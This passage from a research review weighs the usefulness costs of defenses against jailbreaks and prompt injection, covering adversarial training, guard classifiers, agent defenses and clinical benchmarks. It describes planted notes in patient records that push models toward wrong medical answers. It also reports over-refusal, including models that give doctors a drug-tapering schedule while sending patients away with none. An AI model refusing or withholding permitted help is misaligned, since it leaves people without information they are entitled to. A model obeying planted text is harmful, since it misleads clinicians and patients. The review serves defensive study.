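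where p is the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of one). If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity does not make an answer correct, because a wrong dose can appear in a perfectly fluent sentence.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines, and the figure depends on what counts as declining. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each reply with a list of stock refusals. By this count, an ordinary model refused 1.33% of 913 difficult but harmless prompts, and a safety-trained one refused 1.86%. The method counts a full answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, and may miss a refusal in unusual words. Hedging is even harder to count, because a reply that only advises the user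 to see a professional may be as useless as a refusal without quite being one.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a filter's extra delay as the average response time with the filter minus the time without it. Someone reading on a screen may care more about the time to the first word. Suppose a model starts answering after 0.5 seconds and writes for ten more. A filter that takes 0.05 seconds to check the prompt delays the first word to 0.55 seconds. If the filter holds the answer back until it has checked the whole text, the first word appears after more than ten seconds, although the total time hardly changes.

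### Training on altered embeddings

Searching for the most harmful wording at every training step is slow because words do not change smoothly. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, alters the embeddings instead. It minimises

average of [log f(bad | x + δ) − log f(good | x + δ)] − average of log f(y | u).

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the worst permitted change to its embeddings, "bad" is a harmful answer, "good" is a safe one, and f is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The last term preserves ordinary behaviour by rewarding the model for giving the usual answer y to an ordinary question u. Without it, a model could score well by refusing everything.

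A related method, CAPO, trains the model without ordinary questions. It aims for a fixed increase in the model's preference for the safe answer, relative to the original model, and penalises any increase beyond that. MixAT combines altered embeddings with attacks written in real words. Other researchers alter signals deeper inside the network.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes WARDEN, which can be added to all three methods. WARDEN weights each attack in proportion to exp(loss / s), so training concentrates on the attacks that work best. If three attacks have losses of 1, 1 and 4, the third gets 40% of the weight when s is 10 and 91% when s is 1. WARDEN adjusts s during training.

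The table gives some of the results for two small open models, from 2023 and 2024. Attack success is an average over four kinds of attack.

| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, ordinary | 85.6% | 59.1% | 40 of 40 |
| CAPO | 22.6% | 58.2% | 39 of 40 |
| CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1% | 56.5% | 19 of 40 |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 0% | 57.4% | 40 of 40 |
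| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 5.0% | 64.9% | 40 of 40 |
| CAT | 6.3% | 64.2% | 40 of 40 |
| CAT with WARDEN | 0% | 63.6% | 26 of 40 |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 1.3% | 63.5% | 40 of 40 |

The exam scores barely reflect the worst damage. No version in the study lost much more than three points on MMLU, but one stopped answering more than half of the harmless questions. Exams like MMLU usually record which of four letters the model assigns the highest probability, so they don't detect refusals.

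So much refusal may be unnecessary, since the two MixAT versions resisted nearly every attack and still answered all 40 questions. But the questions were simple, and there were so few that a model that refuses 7% of such questions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of answering them all.

### Training on altered prompts

Attacks in real words avoid training on inputs that nobody could type. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two models together, an attacker that rewords requests and a defender that answers them. The attacker disguises harmful requests as harmless ones, but also makes harmless requests look harmful. The defender therefore has to learn when not to refuse. For each answer, it tries to maximise

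reward − β · log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)],

where π is the defender's probability of giving that answer and π₀ is the original model's. The second term discourages the defender from drifting away from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model refused a harmless question 1% of the time and the defender now refuses it half the time. With β = 0.1, as in the study, each refusal costs 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39 units of reward.

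| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.8% → 71.8% | 69.3% → 69.1% |
| Answer quality (Arena-Hard) | 55.5 → 61.3 | 33.6 → 41.0 |
| Attack success (WildJailbreak) | 69.6% → 8.5% | 58.6% → 6.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 82.4% → 81.2% | 84.4% → 88.0% |

The judge preferred the hardened models' answers to the originals', so hardening did not make the writing worse on that test. The hardened Llama model declined 30% of one set of harmless prompts but answered more of the other set, XSTest, than it had before hardening. Testing on XSTest alone would therefore have suggested that hardening reduced over-refusal.

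*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. When a model is trained to refuse a prompt x, the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), a measure of how similarly the two prompts act on the model's weights. K is high when a harmful prompt resembles a harmless one, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

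Lu and colleagues gave three models ordinary safety training, without an attacker, using 20,000 general examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models learned to reject more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Partway through training, one model's probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10%. Lu and colleagues therefore add an earlier training stage that separates the models' internal representations of harmful prompts from those of the harmless look-alikes. They report that this reduces over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability.

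### What resisting planted instructions costs agents

Hardening and filtering can do more harm to models that carry out tasks with e-mail, banking or travel software, because one unnecessary stop can ruin a task with many steps. He and colleagues measured this on 97 tasks with no planted instructions. They trained two models on attacks from two existing attack generators and their own.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, tasks completed | Llama-3.1-8B, tasks completed |
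|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| Supervised, first generator | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| Reinforcement learning, first generator | 54.64% | 29.90% |
| Supervised, second generator | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| Reinforcement learning, second generator | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| Supervised, PIPETTE's attacks | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| Reinforcement learning, PIPETTE's attacks | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| PIPETTE's full method | 64.95% | 41.24% |

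In the worst case, Llama went from 39 completed tasks to 15. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the steps of a recorded successful run. It gives no feedback once the model departs from them, so the model may learn to stop whenever a document contains anything that sounds like an order. Reinforcement learning lets the model choose its own steps and rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the planted instruction. The drop in completed tasks was smaller with every set of attacks, but this reward is also crude, because a model that ignores the planted text and then stops early scores zero, just like one that obeys it.

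PIPETTE's full method also scores individual tokens during training, by comparing how likely each one is when the model is told to ignore the planted text and when it is told to follow it. Neither small model lost any tasks with this method, and their gains of three tasks and one are small enough to be chance. On Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, the completion rate fell only from 93.81% to 92.78%, or one task, while another training method reduced it to 84.54%. The large losses on the small models therefore seem to come mainly from the training method.

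### Guard models and their false alarms

A guard model can screen the prompt, the answer or both, and its speed depends mostly on its size. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) timed two small classifiers at 38 and 53 milliseconds, while large language models that reasoned before deciding took up to 8.6 seconds and raised more false alarms. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) sets a 50-millisecond limit for checks that must finish before the main model starts, and reports 45.78 milliseconds for a single request on a data-centre chip.

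Small guards often react to single words. In the same study, a guard not trained for the task flagged 85 of 238 (35.71%) legitimate legal questions that contained risky terms. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some blocked a lot of safe text and others missed much of the harmful text.

False alarms fairly directly reduce the number of safe tasks an agent completes. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that act in a physical environment. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. A guard that wrongly flagged 26.76% of safe tasks lowered this to 45.15%, while another with few false alarms lowered it only to 59.20%. Most guards multiplied the running time by between 0.91 and 2.22, but the slowest multiplied it by 20.

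Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a guard in a large commercial service. The researchers trained guards on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. An early version, built to be as robust as possible, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased computation by 23.7%.

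The improved system checks the answer token by token as the main model generates it, so the user does not have to wait for the whole answer. But if the guard flags the text partway through, the answer stops there.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the guard needs by reusing signals that the main model already computes. A linear probe multiplies these signals by learned weights and adds the results to give a harm score at every token. By the paper's estimate for one open model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate guard. The developers average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word does not stop an answer. When the score is high, a separate guard model also reads the exchange, and the final decision combines the two scores. In a month of real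 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second guard.

| System | Computing cost of the guard, earlier system = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One guard reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the earlier system added about 24% to the compute needed to run the main model, the newest would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper compares 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but its own test of the earlier design gives 0.073%, and two of the designs that use more compute refused less than the newest one. The 0.38% figure was also a rise in refusals per conversation, whereas the 0.05% figure is a rate per single query.

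These rates include any justified refusals, although Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the 0.38-point rise as refusals of harmless queries. More importantly, an average over all traffic can hide a high rate on one subject. If every refusal in the 0.05% concerned toxicology, and toxicology made up 1% of queries, the guard would refuse 5% of toxicology questions. Sharma's group found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham's group found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate guard did.

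### Rewriting, isolating and voting

Some filters change the input instead of blocking it. For example, a second model can paraphrase a prompt, which breaks attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. But the paraphrase can also drop a qualification or make a precise figure vague. Paraphrasing also delays the answer, and the delay grows with the length of the text. A model that writes 50 words a second would need 40 seconds to paraphrase a 2,000-word document before the main model could start.

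Gentler methods don't change the wording of outside text. Spotlighting puts markers around the text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that plans the task, and MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. He et al. tested all of these, along with two detectors, on the 97 tasks without an attack.

| Defense | Qwen3-4B, tasks completed of 97 | Llama-3.1-8B, tasks completed of 97 |
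|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 39 |
| Spotlighting | 56 | 33 |
| Sandwiching | 59 | 35 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 62 | 31 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 62 | 34 |
| MELON | 53 | 32 |
| CaMeL | 56 | 40 |

Even adding markers led to four to six fewer completed tasks. The detectors discard everything in a flagged document, including what the user needs. With them, Llama completed five to eight fewer tasks, but Qwen completed no fewer. A filter's effect on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another.

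Voting over altered copies of a prompt works much like randomized smoothing for images. SmoothLLM, a method from 2023, makes several copies, changes random characters in each, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. If it changes 10% of the characters, a five-letter word stays intact in only 59% of the copies (0.9⁵), and a changed digit can alter a dose. Ten copies also take about ten times the computing, and the user sees nothing until the vote is over. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested several defenses against jailbreaks and found that many worked well but considerably increased over-refusal.

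### Must a safer model refuse more?

Cui and colleagues created *OR-Bench* mainly to compare models. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and three other models voted on which results were safe. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.836, with newly generated prompts.

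In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation between how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts (over-refusal) and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (harmful compliance). The correlation was −0.032 (p = 0.89). If safety required over-refusal, it would be clearly negative, because models that refused more harmless prompts would give fewer unsafe answers.

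Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define safety. *OR-Bench* counts refusals of harmful prompts, so a model that refused a random 30% of all prompts would score 30% on both of its measures. A general tendency to refuse is therefore enough to produce a strong correlation between the two. Al Hasan and Biswas count any reply without harmful content as safe, even if the model did not refuse, which is closer to what matters.

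The choice of prompts may also have strengthened the *OR-Bench* result. The correlation uses about 1,000 hard prompts, selected from 80,000 because several leading models had refused them. By the paper's estimate, up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, could be harmful. Selecting for refusals would tend to pick these out, so some of the apparent over-refusal may have been justified. Selection also mattered in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), where refusal rates rose sharply when the researchers chose prompts close to the models' boundary between answering and refusing.

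The near-zero correlation is fragile too. One weak model, Airavata, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones. For the five models whose rates the paper lists together, the correlation is −0.04 with Airavata and −0.60 without it, although four models are far too few to support a conclusion. The study's two judge models also differed considerably in which answers they labelled harmful, and labelling errors tend to pull a correlation towards zero.

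Neither study shows how much performance a model gives up to resist attacks, because both used mostly plain harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B did very well in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, with 0.80% over-refusal and 0.16% harmful compliance. But in Paulus's tests, the same model, before hardening, gave harmful answers to 69.6% of the WildJailbreak attacks.

Comparisons between models also mix up how cautious a model is with how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. In the table, the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1.

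| Distance between the average scores | Harmless requests refused when the model refuses 84% of harmful ones | Harmless requests refused when it refuses 95% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

For a given model, lowering the refusal threshold always means refusing more harmless requests. A model that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse more of the harmful ones without refusing as many harmless ones. The extra training stage from Lu's group is meant to improve this distinction, and the best results with MixAT and PIPETTE suggest that hardening need not make a model much less helpful.

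Some over-refusal will remain as long as people can ask the same question for harmless and harmful reasons. A nurse and someone planning a poisoning may both ask what dose of a drug is fatal, and a model given only the question must treat them alike.

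## What defenses have cost in clinical language tasks

Patient records are full of opinions and recommendations, so planted text can look just like a doctor's note. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used 591 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, to test how well existing defenses against prompt injection handle such text and how they affect accuracy when there is no attack. All the results in this section come from written material, such as exam questions, invented scenarios and article abstracts, rather than from patients or clinicians at work. Clinicians took part only by writing scenarios and by checking or grading material.

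### Accuracy on exam questions

Sakib's study treated each exam case as a patient record and added one passage at the end that promoted a wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage, two ordered the model to choose the wrong option and six tried to persuade it, for example with a made-up note from a team of specialists. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, both alone and in MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss the harder cases. In the table, attack success is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model switched to the attacker's option.

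| Defense | Qwen alone, clean accuracy | Qwen alone, attack success | Llama alone, clean accuracy | Llama alone, attack success | Llama in MDAgents, clean accuracy | Llama in MDAgents, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 28.7% | 83.2% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 91.5% | 20.1% | 83.6% | 51.0% | 78.8% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated after the record | 90.4% | 23.6% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 78.2% | 55.5% |
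| Markers around the record | 91.4% | 30.3% | 83.2% | 53.6% | 80.2% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 90.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% | 27.5% | 81.4% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 90.9% | 18.7% | 83.2% | 29.0% | 81.4% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor (removes suspect text) | 90.2% | 14.3% | 83.9% | 17.7% | 80.4% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | – | – | 76.5% | 48.9% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Check and decide again | 90.5% | 4.1% | 82.9% | 5.6% | 81.2% | 7.4% |

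The three defenses that only change the prompt had little effect on clean accuracy, except with Llama in MDAgents, where they lowered it by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The largest drop was 19 questions, which is close to the most that chance could produce. These defenses also gave Llama almost no protection.

The two detectors did not change clean accuracy, so they flagged none of the unattacked records that the systems answered correctly. With about 600 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.5%. PromptGuard 2 caught every passage that contained a direct order but missed all those that used persuasion instead.

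The attack success figures overstate how well the detectors work, because a flagged record gets no answer and the table counts that as a failed attack. PromptGuard 2 left a quarter of the attacked records unanswered. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working could do so by planting an obvious instruction for the detector to flag.

Having several copies of a model discuss the case did not reliably help either. They all read the same planted text, which can push most of them towards the same wrong answer.

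### Did training cause Meta-SecAlign's loss?

Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. Its clean accuracy was 6.7 points lower than ordinary Llama's when each model worked alone (about 40 questions) and 19.5 points lower in MDAgents (about 115 questions), the largest loss of clean accuracy in the study. Attack success fell by only 3.3 points when the model worked alone and 6.2 points in MDAgents.

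The comparison is fair in one important way, because Meta-SecAlign was built from the baseline Llama model. But *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports only a small average performance drop across eight general benchmarks. Medical questions may be unusually sensitive to the training, but differences in how the two groups used the model could also explain the gap.

Meta-SecAlign was trained to treat one part of its input as data and to ignore any instructions there. Sakib and colleagues do not say whether they put the patient record in that part. If they put it elsewhere, the training could not have protected the model. The attack results suggest that they may have done so. When Meta-SecAlign was used alone, one kind of planted instruction still succeeded 87.0% of the time, whereas in its developers' own test on news articles, attack success fell from 52.9% to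 0.0%. The two tests used different attacks, so this is weak evidence.

Input format might also explain why the loss was so much larger in MDAgents. The copies of the model read each other's messages, and a model trained to ignore instructions in data might ignore a reasonable request from another copy. The fixed-rule program that extracted the chosen option from each reply may also have counted correct answers in an unexpected form as wrong.

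Researchers could separate these causes by adjusting the strength of Meta-SecAlign's training, which is stored in a small set of add-on weights. At zero strength, the model is ordinary Llama. They could run MDAgents at zero and at full strength with the same input format, and count unreadable answers separately. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much of the 19.5-point loss comes from the training.

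### Checking notes against the patient's findings

The last row of the table is the researchers' own defense. It is based on the observation that a model often follows a planted note while answering but rejects the same note when asked to check it. Qwen, acting as the checker, rejected 84% to 93% of the planted passages that had misled the systems on MedQA. The defense runs after the system has given its first answer:

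1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model decides whether any judgment supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
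4. The program deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

In one example, the system correctly recommends the drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After an attacker adds a note claiming that experts favour reassurance, the system recommends reassurance instead. The checker finds nothing in the record to support the note, so the program deletes it, and the system recommends the drug again.

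On MedQA, this defense lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Across all the benchmarks, it intervened in about 1% of unattacked records and changed 0.2% of correct answers. Those rates may be higher in a hospital, where records contain many judgments that the checker could wrongly delete. Exam cases consist mostly of findings, because the candidate is supposed to supply the judgment.

The extra processing uses about 8,000 tokens per exam record and costs about $2 per 1,000 records. A 15-sentence case needs 15 labelling calls to the small model, one or two calls to the larger one, and sometimes a second run of the whole system. A hospital record with 1,000 sentences would need 1,000 labelling calls, which would cost roughly 10 cents at about 500 tokens per call and the same prices. Sakib and colleagues report no running times, but the labelling calls do not depend on each other, so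 they could run in parallel to limit the delay.

### True notes that the defense removes

Sakib's group tested whether the defense also discards good advice by adding notes that looked like the planted ones but supported the correct answer. They report the effect on accuracy, but not how many true notes the defense removed.

| System | No note | True note | True note, with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
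| Qwen alone | 90.9% | 98.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen in MDAgents | 89.3% | 98.1% | 92.6% |
| Llama alone | 83.2% | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| Llama in MDAgents | 81.4% | 96.3% | 89.7% |

With the defense, the systems kept between a quarter and just over half of the improvement from the true note. On the hardest questions, Qwen's accuracy was 37% without a note, 83% with a true note, and 52% with a true note and the defense.

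The checker keeps a note only if it can confirm it from the findings and its own knowledge, so it tends to discard specialist advice when that advice matters most, on questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly by itself. In 92% of the cases where the checker removed a true note and the system answered incorrectly, the system also got the question wrong when it was not given the note at all. This resembles excessive invariance in image models.

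Removing parts of the defense shows the trade-off between protection and the use of true notes. The figures below are for Qwen on 100 MedQA questions under two kinds of attack, and on 50 of the hardest questions.

| Version | Attack success, alone / MDAgents | Accuracy with a true note, alone / MDAgents | Accuracy with a true note, hardest questions, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defense | 12% / 10% | 92% / 95% | 52% |
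| No separation of findings from judgments | 23% / 26% | 99% / 98% | 64% |
| Every judgment deleted without a check | 7% / 5% | 93% / 92% | 40% |

Without the first step, the planted note becomes part of the evidence and can count as support for its own claims. The same is true of accurate notes, so more of them are kept. Deleting every judgment protects best, but on the hardest questions it leaves accuracy only slightly above the 37% that Qwen scored with no note.

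An attacker who rewrote the text after each answer, up to five times, still succeeded against the defense in 27% to 35% of cases. The defense also doesn't check whether the findings themselves are true, so it can't catch a false laboratory value.

### Refusals of harmless clinical questions

A defense can also make a model refuse ordinary clinical questions. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) measured this effect for four defenses on 13 open models, several of them trained on medical text. The first is a stricter system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that tells the model to prioritize those instructions over anything in retrieved documents. In the second, a small model rewrites the user's question to remove suspicious commands. In the third, a small model removes commands from the retrieved documents. The fourth combines the second and third.

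The table gives the share of harmless questions that six of the models refused. The questions came from medical exams and a set of research questions.

| Model | No defense | Stricter system prompt | Question rewritten | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.1% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1% | 4.7% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.3% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Meditron-7B | 38.2% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 28.9% |
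| Meditron-70B | 16.0% | 33.3% | 17.0% | 33.6% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 19.9% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 33.0% |

For most models, refusal rates moved only a few percentage points up or down. If the harmless questions came only from the benchmark's test portion, there were about 270 of them, so one point is about three questions. The increases for Meditron-70B and MMed-Llama-3-8B are far too large to be chance.

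The stricter system prompt seems to have caused both increases. The combined defense supposedly leaves that prompt out, but its refusal rates across the 13 models closely follow those of the stricter prompt, so it probably includes the prompt. Meditron-70B got little protection in return. The share of its answers judged seriously harmful rose from 94.0% to 98.5% when the attack was in the question and fell from 53.1% to 48.4% when the attack was in a retrieved document.

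The table omits the third defense because it had nothing to act on in these questions, so its refusal rates match those with no defense. Its main risk is deleting a true recommendation from a clinical guideline. Refusal rates would not measure that error or the loss of a detail when a question is rewritten.

A judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B, labeled each reply as a refusal or not. A second judge agreed with its labels on 79.2% of replies and a third on 91.7%, so small differences in the table mean little.

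### How long health guards take

*CareGuardAI* is a guard system for chatbots that answer patients' questions. One model classifies the question and can ask the patient for missing facts, such as pregnancy. A second writes the answer, and two more score it for clinical risk and for false claims. If either score is too high, the second model rewrites the answer, up to three times. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) report that the system takes an average of 13.8 seconds per question. At most 1.1% of questions needed a rewrite, so nearly all of that time is spent on the first pass.

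The patient sees nothing until both scores have been computed. The researchers do not report how long the answering model takes by itself, so the added delay is unknown.

The system blocked only 0.2% to 1.3% of answers, but Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too cautious with low-risk questions. In one of their examples, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The ordinary model advises her to ask her healthcare provider and adds that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The guarded answer refers her to a specialist and includes only that aspirin is sometimes used and carries risks. The researchers rated the first answer as high-risk, but it contains the one fact that might prompt a woman at risk to ask about treatment, and block rates do not measure the loss of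 such information.

*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) shows the added time more clearly. Tessa was a chatbot for people with eating disorders, and a US charity suspended it in 2023 after it gave weight-loss advice. Reddy and Reddy tested possible safeguards with a small Google model and 100 artificial prompts, half of them unsafe. The times and token counts below are multiples of those for the unguarded model.

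| Safeguard | Unsafe prompts blocked, of 50 | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer and safety verdict in one call | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Separate judge for the prompt | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Separate judge for the answer | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Both judges | 50 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

The paper's text gives 47 instead of 50 for the judge that reads the prompt. More importantly, Reddy and Reddy counted the safe prompts that each safeguard flagged but did not publish the counts. The keyword filter seems likely to raise false alarms because it blocks any two- to four-digit number followed by "calories". That would stop a patient in recovery from asking about a 2,500-calorie meal plan set by a dietitian.

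### A text classifier that lost no accuracy

Training a model to ignore misleading patterns does not always lower clean accuracy. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) worked on a classifier that labels medical articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. The classifier tended to rely on an article's topic instead of its methods.

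One of their remedies was domain-adversarial training, in which a second classifier predicts an article's topic from the first model's internal signals, and training adjusts the first model to make that prediction harder. Unlike the adversarial training discussed so far, this method doesn't alter the inputs. Their other remedy, masking, replaces the names of diseases, drugs and similar terms with general labels in half of the training articles.

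The researchers tested the classifier on 33,205 articles, then again after replacing medical terms with others of the same type and randomly deleting, adding or swapping words. The table gives F1 scores and the share of correct labels the classifier lost because of these changes.

| Training | F1, clean articles | F1, altered articles | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
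| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Domain-adversarial training slightly raised the overall F1 score on clean articles, and it raised the F1 score that weights every article type equally from 0.668 to 0.677. Used alone, it barely helped on altered articles, and it lengthened training from 11.25 to 19.8 hours. Masking provided most of the robustness and did not lower the overall clean score.

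Ignoring the topic probably reduces clean performance only slightly, because whether a study is a randomised trial doesn't depend on which drug it tests. Topic does carry some information, though, since clean F1 fell to 0.661 when Ming and colleagues masked terms in every training article. Topic words therefore seem to act like the useful non-robust features in images.

The result is weak evidence about defenses against deliberate attacks because the changes to the articles were random. Sorting articles is also very different from treating patients. The closest medical result for true adversarial training is from Pramana's vision-language model, which lost less than three points.

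### Refusals caused by general safety training

Developers also train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, disguised or not. This general safety training is easy to confuse with adversarial training because both can make a model refuse a legitimate medical question. But its purpose is not to harden the model against altered inputs, so the refusals it causes are not a cost of that hardening.

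*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier, refused harmless health requests. As in *OR-Bench*, a language model rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones. The researchers started with 2,306 harmful requests about health and kept the 31,920 rewritten versions that at least four of seven screening models judged harmless. On a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 81.1%.

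| Model | Hard prompts refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% |
| Meditron-7B | 6.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% |

The average refusal rate on the hard subset was 42%, but it had to be at least 33% because the subset contains only prompts that at least 10 of the same 30 models had refused. The subset is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how often they refuse ordinary health questions.

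Some of the refusals may also have been right. One supposedly harmless prompt, which 15 models refused, asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". This seems to be a request to make images of a skin mark support a false diagnosis. A prompt could enter the set even if three of the seven screening models classified it as harmful. People checked the categories of a sample of the original harmful requests, but the paper describes no human check of the rewritten ones.

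A model that rarely refuses can still be unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and by that measure Qwen-Max refused almost nothing. But a judge model found at least a partial answer in only about 70% of Qwen-Max's replies. Meditron-7B also refused few prompts, yet fewer than 10% of its replies were useful.

### What models tell doctors but not patients

A reply can also omit important information without being a refusal. To measure this, a physician wrote 60 clinical scenarios for a 2026 study and tested six models on them. The scenarios included 22 pairs, each describing one case first in a patient's words and then in a doctor's. In one pair, the patient has been taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the doctor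 a schedule for reducing the dose but told the patient to seek medical help.

The physician listed the critical actions that a good answer to each scenario should include. Some, such as giving a schedule for reducing a drug's dose, were likely to conflict with safety training. The models included 68.9% of these safety-sensitive actions when answering patients and 82.0% when answering doctors, a difference of 13.1 points. For other critical actions, the difference was 1.7 points. The models therefore often had the information but did not give it to the patient.

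The comparison of critical actions is weaker than it appears because it covers only five models and eight pairs of scenarios. When each pair is treated as one observation, the difference between the two kinds of action could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Besides who was asking, the paired questions also differed in their wording and in what they asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the actions, including those in its own answers, and nobody checked the grades independently.

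Opus also scored each answer for harmful omissions, but these scores depended heavily on the grader. A second judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave a score of zero to 86.6% of the answers in which Opus had found an omission, probably because of the scoring guide Gemini used. The guide allowed only a very low omission score if a reply offered the patient at least one practical step, such as going to an emergency department. A developer who relied on this judge could conclude that a model was safe even though it left out information that patients needed.

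However, two physicians who used the same scoring guide mostly agreed with Gemini. The guide may therefore be more at fault than the judge, or Opus may have been too strict. The ranking of models also changed with the grader. By Opus's scores, Opus withheld more from patients than from doctors by the widest margin, while by Gemini's scores, Opus treated the two groups almost the same and Llama 4 had the widest margin.

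The study does not show that safety training caused the difference. Before testing, the physician ranked the models by how much safety training they seemed to have had. This ranking barely correlated (0.10) with how much more each model told doctors, although five models are too few to rule out a relationship.

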